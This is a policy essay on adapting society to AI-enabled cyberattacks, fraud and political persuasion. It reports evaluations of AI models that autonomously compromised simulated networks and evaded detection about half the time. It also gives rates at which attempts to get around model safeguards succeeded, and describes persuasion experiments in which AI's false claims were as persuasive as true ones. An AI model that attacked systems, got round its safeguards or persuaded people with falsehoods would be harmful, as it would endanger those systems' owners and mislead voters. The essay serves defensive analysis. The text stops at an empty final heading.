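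Spending on resilience to AI is small so far. British government grants for protecting societal systems come to at most £4 million, and a fund from Microsoft and OpenAI holds $2 million. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience to AI is only one of the causes that pledge covers.

Simons and colleagues object that talk of resilience can be unfair, because it can make a technology seem inevitable and leave the people it affects to adjust to it. Suppose a company earns £20 million by releasing a model early, and 1,000 hospitals then spend £50,000 each on protection against it. The hospitals spend £50 million in total, so society loses £30 million. The company's accounts show only its profit, and calling the hospitals "resilient" hides the loss to society.

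Simons and colleagues answer that companies can contribute to resilience too, for example by providing monitoring tools that help customers notice a failing AI agent. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, and have limited incentives to invest in resilience. They discuss liability and insurance as ways to change that. If the company in the example had to pay the hospitals' £50 million, it would have a reason to wait, and the protection would still work by lowering the hospitals' vulnerability. The fairness objection therefore concerns who pays for a measure, which can be decided separately from which factor the measure reduces.

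### What still needs a state

Adaptation is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on a single authority. Toner presents it as less authoritarian than indefinite controls on models, and points out that local governments, companies and individuals can all work on it. That is true of backups and staff training, but other ways of lowering vulnerability have always needed a state. Chile's buildings survived the 2010 earthquake as well as they did partly because the authorities enforced a building code.

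Vaccines have a similar problem. Suppose a vaccination costs someone £20 in time and money, saves him £15 in expected illness, and saves the people he might infect £30. He will refuse it if he thinks only of himself, although everyone together would gain £25. Governments respond with subsidies, free clinics or compulsion. Bengio and colleagues argue that the benefits of resilience to AI in general are also spread so widely that each organisation tends to invest too little in it.

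Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation requires institutions that can solve collective action problems, often across borders, and that it took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. Their case for adaptation begins with the difficulty of controlling many developers, but persuading thousands of hospitals, water companies and households to change is also hard. A quarantine or compulsory vaccination can also restrict more people's freedom than a rule for a few AI companies would.

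For any particular threat, it therefore helps to know whether one hospital or household gains from protecting itself when its neighbours don't. If it does, protection can spread without central direction. Somebody has to organise the whole group if an attacker would just move to the neighbour, or an infection would come back from next door.

### Four questions to ask of a threat

The following questions, drawn from the arguments above, can help readers decide whether lower exposure and vulnerability can prevent most of the harm from a threat. No single author sets them out.

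1. Can society keep people or systems out of the hazard's reach at a tolerable cost? Disconnecting a water plant's controls from the internet may be cheap. Moving everybody away from a hazard that covers the planet is impossible.
2. Does a known measure protect against the whole class of attack? A defence against one method loses its value when an adaptive attacker changes method. It also has to be strong enough to keep up with a growing hazard.
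3. Does partial coverage help? If protecting half the targets prevents about half the harm, defenders can start at once and improve as they go. If attackers can find the unprotected half, or one failure is enough for disaster, early progress may bring almost no benefit.
4. Can people contain the damage and repair it? If they can, a failed defence is costly but teaches them something. If they can't, the other defences have to work the first time.

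Cyclones in Bangladesh show how the answers combine. People can move out of the storm's path for a few days, a raised shelter protects them from most storms, and each additional shelter helps the families near it. The fourth answer is mixed, because the country can rebuild houses but can't bring back the dead. Three favourable answers were enough for Bangladesh to cut deaths enormously, even though the storms stayed as strong.

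The fourth question matters most when the answers to the others are unfavorable. A threat that people can't avoid, that no known measure covers and that exploits every gap may still be tolerable if each incident is small and reversible. If the first serious incident could do permanent harm, the remaining option is to make the hazard less likely.

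## AI-enabled cyberattacks

Much of the damage from most cyberattacks is reversible. An accounting firm hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, can restore its files from a backup and fix whatever let the attackers in. Reducing exposure and vulnerability should therefore work well against this threat. The case is weaker for a hospital, because patients may die while its systems are down, and that harm is permanent.

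If we treat the attack as the source of harm, the hazard is how often attackers try and how skilled they are. AI models increase the hazard by doing work that used to need experts. Exposure covers the systems that attackers can reach over the internet or through shared software and suppliers. Two hospitals on different continents are equally exposed to a flaw in a program they both run, so location is a poor measure of exposure. Vulnerability includes unpatched software flaws, missing backups and staff who can't work without a computer.

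Bernardi and colleagues use cyberterrorism as one of their examples of adaptation. In their scenario, a small terrorist group uses a future AI system to attack a power grid or another essential service. States have already used cyberattacks, without AI, to cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities and damage Iran's nuclear programme. Terrorists may be more willing to attack than states because they fear retaliation less.

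Bernardi and colleagues suggest making the attack harder or riskier through international agreements on prosecuting cyberterrorists and better detection of intruders. Defenders could also use AI to find and repair software flaws, and warn each other about attacks. If the attack still succeeds, backup power keeps hospitals running while engineers follow a rehearsed plan to restart the grid. Prosecution acts on the hazard, and most of the other measures reduce vulnerability. They also list compensation, which spreads the loss among more people. These measures work whichever AI model the terrorists used, but their effectiveness depends on how capable that model is.

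### What AI models can do in a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on short exercises and on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025.

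Taking over the simulated network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and that the test couldn't show how it would do against good defences.

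In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated the growth of these skills using the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that this task length doubled every eight months, which is less than threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year.

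Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then exceeded both trends. The margin is unclear because only six of the tasks took experts eight hours or more, the two models solved nearly all of those six, and AISI estimated many of the human times instead of measuring them. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, so the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. A later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation with industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10.

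AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026) reports that AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had.

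| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs still leave some uncertainty, since a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would succeed in all twelve about once in 20 tries. The larger doubts concern the test setup. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a standard Windows protection, the network's software lacked the latest fixes, and there was no security team. A mistake in the network's settings also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

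Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both results can be right, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy lacked some common defences. Irregular also found that the model's success rate at avoiding detection was 52 per cent, barely above its predecessor's 51 per cent. If that holds for real networks, monitoring for intruders remains useful even as attacks improve.

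### From capability to attacks

A more capable model does not automatically lead to more attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and caused no catastrophe when it was released. This is reasonable evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a hazard can grow a great deal without causing a catastrophe in the first months after a release.

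Bengio and colleagues report, citing AI companies' own analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Some online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state benefits, were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These reports don't show whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI, so they are weak evidence of how much AI has increased the hazard.

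Lower costs could matter as much as greater skill. Suppose a criminal gang spends £20,000 on expert labour for each attack and one attack in ten succeeds. It has to collect £200,000 from each successful attack to break even, so it targets large companies. If a model cuts the cost of an attempt to £500 and the success rate stays the same, the gang breaks even at £5,000, and a dental practice becomes worth attacking even though its software is no worse than before.

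A run on Zero Energy cost $168, but a real attack would cost more. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's view that an attacker would still need to get into the network and avoid or outrun its defenders.

### Disconnecting and dividing networks

The simplest way to reduce exposure is to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put this near the top of its advice after the Zero Energy result. It also recommends placing the remaining systems behind an identity check, and keeping a list of what is connected and who owns it, because an organisation can't disconnect a server it has forgotten.

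Segmentation divides a network into sections with barriers between them, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the rest. A hospital might have 500 computers in five sections of 100, arranged in a row. Without barriers, an intruder who enters at one end reaches all 500. If he has a 50 per cent chance of crossing each barrier, he reaches about 194 on average. If a better AI model raises that chance to 90 per cent, he reaches about 410, so the barriers protect about 90 computers instead of 306.

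Zero Energy suggests that this loss is realistic. The network had separate parts for office work, administration and research, but the two Astra models gained control of the research part in every completed run. An error in the network's settings let them reach internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. AISI's own review had missed the error, and an ordinary hospital is unlikely to check its barriers more carefully. Full disconnection is more reliable, although people can still carry malicious software across on a laptop or memory stick.

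Neither measure does much to reduce the risk from software that many organisations share. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved, but the outage showed how many organisations a single supplier's software can disrupt within hours.

### Repairing flaws before attackers use them

A patch is a software fix that the developer publishes and each user has to install. It protects completely against the flaw it repairs, but publishing it also shows attackers where the flaw is, so anyone who hasn't installed it is at greater risk. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in May 2017, roughly two months after Microsoft published a patch.

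The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws in exposed systems within hours, but most take far longer. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* covered flaws in firewalls and similar internet-facing devices that attackers were already exploiting. Organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year, and the median repair took 32 days.

Faster attacks increase exposure proportionally more for organisations that patch quickly. Suppose attackers need five days to work out from a newly published fix how to attack unpatched systems. A firm that installs the fix after 32 days is exposed for 27 days, while one that installs it after three days is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the slow firm's exposure rises only slightly, to 31 days, but the quick firm is now exposed for two. The quick firm can avoid this by patching on the first day,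 but it will then have less time to check that the patch doesn't break something, as CrowdStrike's update did.

Patching does not protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found and used two such flaws while being tested on something else. An organisation attacked this way has to depend on its barriers, monitoring and backups.

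Memory-safe programming languages prevent many flaws. In older languages such as C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers can exploit this. A memory-safe language such as Rust rejects most of these mistakes before the program runs, or stops the program when one occurs.

Google began writing much of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's serious security flaws in 2019 to under 20 per cent in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (2025) by Google's Jeff Vander Stoep. The yearly number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Google did this without rewriting most of the old code, because new code tends to contain the most flaws.

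These are some of the best figures for any measure in this field, and the protection doesn't weaken when attackers get a better model, because there is no flaw for the model to find. But attackers can still get in through stolen passwords and configuration mistakes. Users also benefit only when they replace their software, and a hospital may keep a scanner for 15 years.

### What AI has helped defenders repair

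It is hard to judge how much using AI to find security flaws has helped defenders, because companies tend to announce how many flaws a model has found and say less about how many have been fixed.

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by two US government research agencies, the entrants' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. The models of 2026 are much stronger, so these figures probably underestimate what such systems can do now.

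A repair protects users only once they install it. If developers repair 80 of every 100 flaws that AI finds, and users install 54 per cent of the repairs, a typical machine has about 43 of the 100 flaws fixed. The other 37 repairs are public but not installed, and attackers can study them. Finding more flaws can therefore leave a hospital that rarely updates worse off, while a company that updates automatically becomes safer.

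Mistakes in an organisation's own settings are easier to fix because the owner can correct them without waiting for a supplier. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used AI to search for such mistakes on their own research platform. A small security team could do this every week if it had access to a good model.

### Backups and time to respond

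A backup lets an organisation restore its data whatever method the attackers used, so it also works against attackers who adapt. But it must be out of the attackers' reach, and someone must have practised restoring from it.

For *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* (2024), Sophos, a company that sells protection against ransomware, surveyed nearly 3,000 organisations that had been hit by it. In 94 per cent of cases, the attackers had tried to damage the backups. The median cost of recovery was $3 million where they succeeded and $375,000 where they didn't. That eightfold difference probably overstates the effect of the backups, since organisations that protect them well tend to be better prepared in other ways too.

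Backups can't make stolen information secret again. The fictional company in Zero Energy does sensitive commercial research, and a competitor who had copied that research would still have it after the company recovered. Backups also don't keep a service running while technicians restore it, so a hospital needs paper records, backup power and an agreement with neighbouring hospitals for the first few days.

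An organisation can lose less if it notices an attack early. According to Diario TI, the NCSC expects attacks by the new models to be detectable, but says this helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A firm whose only technician works nine to five leaves its network unwatched for 16 hours overnight, long enough for more than half of those runs to finish. A larger company with staff on duty all night would have several chances to interrupt them.

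### Restricting Astra's cyber features

OpenAI has tried to reduce the hazard directly. In September 2026, it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can turn unknown flaws into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can, given a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

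The public can use Astra, but OpenAI initially limited its advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added software that checks for misuse across conversations. Separate monitoring guards against the model attacking outside systems unprompted, which would be a loss of control rather than misuse.

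In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. The company reported these figures for its own test requests, and real attackers will look for different ones. Refusals are also only one layer of protection.

Restrictions have a large advantage over patches and backups because they protect people who do nothing. If Astra refuses to help a criminal, the dental practice with no technician benefits as much as a bank. But the restrictions apply only to one company's models. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in cyber skills, and the NCSC expects some to be as capable as Astra during 2027.

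OpenAI also expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, and it addresses this by checking who the user is. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes an earlier scheme in which individuals and companies prove their identity and receive more capable models as they pass stricter checks. By April 2026, OpenAI was extending the scheme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams that protect important software.

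If the scheme works, these teams can make good use of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. Organisations that install patches late most need the extra months but will benefit least from them.

### Who can protect themselves

The four questions from the general argument have different answers for different victims.

| Question | Well-maintained online services | Hospitals and small firms | Industrial equipment |
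|---|---|---|---|
| Can they keep systems out of reach? | Partly, since customers need access | Partly, but many systems must share data | Often, by separating controls from the internet |
| Do known measures cover the whole class of attack? | Mostly, in combination | Mostly, but many lack staff and money | Less well, because updates can mean stopping the plant |
| Does partial coverage help? | Yes | Yes, if attackers don't simply move | Yes for separate plants, less for a connected grid |
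| Can they contain and repair the damage? | Usually, except for stolen data | Files yes, harm to patients no | Sometimes, but new machinery may take months to arrive |

A well-run online service can probably prevent most of the harm by reducing its exposure and vulnerability. Its engineers can patch every system within hours, monitor the network overnight and restore data from a protected backup. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the necessary tools and standards already exist and only the urgency is new. He also cautioned that Zero Energy doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

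Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Zero Energy may be better protected than many of those companies. The advice is familiar, but organisations have been slow to follow it, as shown by the Australian government bodies that fell short of required practice. A small firm without enough staff can move its email and files to a large provider that patches the software automatically. This lowers the firm's vulnerability but increases the number of customers who share the provider's flaws.

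AI may also change the effect of partial coverage by making attacks easier to launch. In the earlier example with two sites, an attacker made one attempt a year, so protecting site A sent him to B and the defenders gained nothing. If AI lets him attack both sites every year, the expected loss starts at 160 instead of 80. Protecting A reduces it to 100, because he would have attacked B anyway. Each organisation that protects itself then reduces the total loss, although everyone faces more attacks. A gang that still needs people to choose victims and negotiate would be closer to the original example.

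Hospitals need help that individual managers can't arrange. A manager can pay for backups and practise working on paper, but can't make the manufacturer of a scanner issue a patch. Regulators could require manufacturers to support their equipment for as long as hospitals normally use it, and health services could share a security team that works through the night. Both would take longer than the few months that restrictions on models are likely to delay criminals. Restrictions are therefore worth keeping while hospitals improve their defences, even if criminals eventually get around them.

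Industrial equipment is even harder to update, because a water company can't stop its pumps every time a supplier releases a patch. Keeping the equipment off the internet protects it better. When Mythos Preview first failed to complete the Cooling Tower test, it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the industrial controls, so the attempt revealed little about its skill with those controls. The later version completed the test. For internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, the NCSC recommends replacing or disconnecting them. Until then, the owner should assume an attacker may already be inside.

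## AI-enabled fraud and persuasion

Even if a company's software is patched, a criminal can use AI to trick its accounts clerk into sending money. The criminal might clone the finance director's voice from a recording or have a chatbot write emails in her style. The hazard here is the number and quality of fake messages. Exposure is the number of people they reach who can make a payment, and vulnerability is the share of those people who pay.

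### Calling back on a known number

Suppose criminals make 1,000 fake calls a year to the companies in one region. One call in ten reaches somebody who can make a payment, and one in twenty of those people pays:

1,000 calls × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 losses a year

The companies then adopt a rule that nobody makes an unusual payment before calling the person who asked for it, on a number the company already had. If this cuts the success rate from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, expected losses fall to 0.25 payments a year, or one every four years. Even if AI lets the criminals make ten times as many calls, the companies would expect to lose 2.5 payments a year, half as many as before the rule.

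These figures are illustrative. The success rate would be 0.25 per cent if the rule worked whenever staff followed it and they skipped it 5 per cent of the time. If they skipped it 20 per cent of the time, the rate would be 1 per cent, and ten times as many calls would cause 10 losses. It also matters who skips it. If 5 per cent of the companies never call back and the criminals find out which ones, they can direct all 1,000 calls to those companies and get their five payments again. Payment software that requires a second employee to record the call is therefore safer than a memo telling staff to make it.

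The rule of hanging up and calling a known number protects people only when the criminal impersonates someone they can reach another way. A grandparent can call the grandchild's usual number, but the victim of a fake investment adviser has no genuine adviser to call, and calling back reaches the criminal.

### Losses to fraud in 2025

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its report for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* gives the totals, and IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists losses by type. The AI-related losses for the two types below come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to trick a company into sending money.

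| Type of crime | Reported losses | Linked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| All cyber-enabled crime | nearly $21 billion | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | over $30 million |

Scammers often target people over about 60 with cloned "family in distress" calls, and older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, the American association for older people. Only about 4 per cent of all reported losses were linked to AI. The true share is probably higher, because victims who don't realise a voice was cloned would report an ordinary phone call. The FBI acknowledges that its count may be too low.

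Bacudo (2026) reports in *UK fraud losses rise as AI scams drive new warnings* that British losses to "authorised push payment" fraud, in which criminals trick victims into making the payment themselves, rose 19 per cent to £576.4 million in 2025. But losses from impersonation and fake invoices fell to their lowest level in several years. Payment Expert (2026) puts them at less than a quarter of the total, down from more than half in 2020. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, gave education campaigns part of the credit.

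Another likely reason is Confirmation of Payee, a service that checks whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. Britain's largest banks began introducing it in 2020. Like a call-back, it checks what the criminal claims against a record he doesn't control. Nobody appears to have measured call-back rules on a similar scale, so this is the nearest evidence on whether they work. The timing alone doesn't prove that the service caused the fall.

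A name check doesn't help a victim who intends to pay the person named, as is often the case in purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams. Losses from these scams rose 35 per cent to £437 million. Some criminals may have switched to them because impersonation had become harder.

### Payment delays and refunds

British law now gives banks more time to process an outgoing payment when they suspect fraud, as Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust* explains. The delay gives staff a chance to talk to the customer, which some staff call "breaking the spell". It is also easier to stop a payment than to retrieve it. After the refund rules described below came in, banks recovered only 16 per cent of the money in qualifying claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). One payment firm told the evaluators that after it introduced holds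 on risky payments, its losses were about half what it had forecast. It had also installed new detection models and customer warnings, so we can't tell how much the holds contributed.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of this fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, whereas receiving banks had generally paid nothing before. Refunds move the loss from victims to banks without reducing it, since the criminal keeps the money, but they give banks a reason to reduce their customers' vulnerability.

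Frontier Economics found that losses to scams over Britain's main instant-payment system were about 21 per cent lower in the first year of the new rules than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The 19 per cent rise in losses does not necessarily contradict this, because that figure counts claims by the date banks closed them. Victims of investment fraud can take 18 months to report it, so many of the 2025 claims concern payments made before the rules took effect.

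The rules applied to every bank at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group. Their best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. Some of that difference would have arisen anyway, because firms that have an unusually bad year tend to have a more normal one next. Several firms also said in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to invest in prevention.

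Some of the fraud moved to payments to foreign accounts, which the rules don't cover. Losses on these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused all of this £39 million increase, it offset a little over half of the saving. The evaluators counted the increase as a cost, along with the banks' own spending and an allowance for scams not yet reported, and arrived at a net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. They still think the policy was worthwhile because fraud would probably have grown without it.

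Several groups remain unprotected:

- people who send money abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange
- companies larger than a microenterprise, which are common targets of fake invoices
- victims who lose more than £85,000, unless their bank chooses to pay the rest
- customers whom the bank judges to have been too careless

About half of all victims never ask for their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that banks refunded 88 per cent of losses on qualifying claims in the first 18 months of the refund policy. PSR (2026) also found no sign that people had become significantly less cautious, but this is weak evidence about how refunds affect behaviour because only 24 per cent of surveyed consumers knew about the policy.

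UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for tougher duties on social media companies, where much of the fraud begins. The argument is sound because a platform that removes a fake advertisement protects customers of every bank, including customers the refund rules don't cover, although banks would also benefit if others shared the cost. The regulator planned to consult on the rules in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

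### What counts as vulnerability to persuasion

The same technology can influence people's opinions. A political party or a foreign government could have a chatbot talk to millions of voters at once. Exposure is then the attention people give the chatbot, which depends on how many read or answer its messages and for how long.

Vulnerability is harder to define, especially for persuasion. Losing money to fraud is clearly a harm, but people should change their minds when they hear a good argument. A voter whom no argument could move would be invulnerable to persuasion but also unable to learn from it. In their election example, Bernardi and colleagues count it as harm if voters adopt false beliefs they would not otherwise hold, or weigh the candidates in a way their authentic selves would not. Researchers can check whether beliefs are false, but they have no agreed way to measure an authentic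 self. Most experiments measure how much a message changes people's views, whether or not the message is true.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

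Human persuaders chosen at random from the public could win £10, and the others could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. Some returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
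|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models' lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who read more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

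The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

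The participants were also paid to stay in the conversation. Suppose a campaign messages a million voters and 1 per cent of them chat with its AI model for 15 minutes. If those people move by 12.9 points, the average shift across the million is 0.13 points, falling to 0.02 by the follow-up. A shift of 0.13 points could matter in a very close election if the conversations took place in the last week, but it would not amount to mass control of opinion. Repeated conversations might have a larger or more lasting effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

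### Warnings and training

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that seeing a weak version of a misleading argument helps people resist the full version, much as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) summarises the research since then. A 2010 review found that this "inoculation" works in a range of settings and also protects against arguments it didn't cover. In a later field experiment, researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation to roughly 5.4 million YouTube users.

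The videos taught people to recognise emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. The AI models in the British experiments relied on many factual claims, so a viewer who had learned to spot those techniques might notice nothing wrong.

Two trials in 2026 tested ways to protect people from AI persuaders. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued with them about politics. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can instruct such models to persuade and that the answers may be one-sided. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48 per cent, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

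Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of notice on 1,500 British adults. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw an "AI-generated" label moved 13.1. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions and its aim of persuading them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system, but almost all the participants knew that without a label.

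These are large reductions for a few sentences of text. But both trials measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so neither shows how long the protection lasts, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that people would get used to the notice. A covert campaign would also omit the notice or lie in it. A general warning doesn't depend on the campaign's honesty, but if it halves the effect of each conversation, twice as many conversations would cancel the gain. By comparison, the call-back rule in the first example cut losses twentyfold.

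### Making a lie useless

Requiring clerks to call back protects the company even when they believe a fake call, whereas training works only if they recognise the call as fake. Suppose training lets staff recognise 80 per cent of the fake calls that would otherwise succeed, cutting the success rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If better voice clones then reduce recognition to 40 per cent, the success rate rises to 3 per cent and losses triple, even though staff are as careful as before. Under the call-back rule, better clones help the criminal only when someone fails to call back.

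Detection also produces false alarms. If a company gets 1,000 genuine requests for every fake one and its staff wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the genuine ones, they will raise 20 false alarms for every fake request. If the rule is to check every unusual request with the same two-minute call, nobody has to decide who sounds suspicious.

Such a procedure needs a moment when someone can stop the harm, such as when a payment is about to be made, and a source of information that the attacker doesn't control. Neither exists when a message changes a voter's opinion on housing policy, because nobody can pause the change and no authority can confirm which opinion is correct. Some lies about elections are easier to deal with. A voter who is told that polling day has moved can check with the electoral authority, however convincing the message was.

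### A fake recording before an election

Bernardi and colleagues give an election example that includes both problems. Suppose a fake recording of a candidate admitting to taking bribes appears three days before a vote, and thousands of automated accounts spread it.

As avoidance measures, governments can criminalise election interference, within the limits of free speech, and platforms can require users to prove they are human before opening an account. A criminal law will probably do little against an operator in a hostile country, but checks on new accounts work wherever the operator is.

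Once the recording is out, platforms can label or remove it, and other users can add corrections. Cameras and editing software can attach a record of where a file came from, which lets the candidate prove that her own videos are genuine. The lack of such a record doesn't prove that the recording is fake, because a real recording from a whistleblower might not have one either.

After the vote, an impartial investigation can establish what happened and help restore trust. In extreme cases the authorities can rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. If the rerun came months later, the effect of the original persuasion would have faded, as it did in the persuasion experiments. But a rerun would be expensive, and a losing candidate could demand one by blaming AI for a fair defeat.

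### When distrust is the harm

People who learn that any recording could be fake may stop believing real ones. A politician caught on tape can then say that AI made the recording, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Training the public to be suspicious of recordings could therefore help dishonest politicians.

How much this matters depends on how much of what people see is true. Suppose a voter reads ten true reports for every false one and would believe them all. A campaign that makes her half as likely to believe any report would, on average, lead her to doubt ten true reports for every false one. With that mix of reports, training is worthwhile only if it lowers belief in false reports much more than in true ones.

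The evidence on this is mixed. In the American trial, the warning lowered trust in AI by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also made people resist accurate information. In the British trial, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. A health ministry that used a chatbot to give honest advice about vaccines might meet the same disapproval if it were open about its aim.

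The objection applies much less to procedures. A clerk who calls everyone back doesn't have to distrust anyone, and voters can rely on an electoral authority's website.

Hackenburg and colleagues expect the accuracy of AI persuasion in ordinary political argument, where no such procedure exists, to depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on the audience. Developers can reduce the hazard by training models to avoid false claims and refuse to run covert campaigns. Someone with an open-weight model can remove those limits but still needs accounts and an audience, so a platform that blocks mass fake accounts can hinder them whichever model they use.

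## AI-enabled biological attacks

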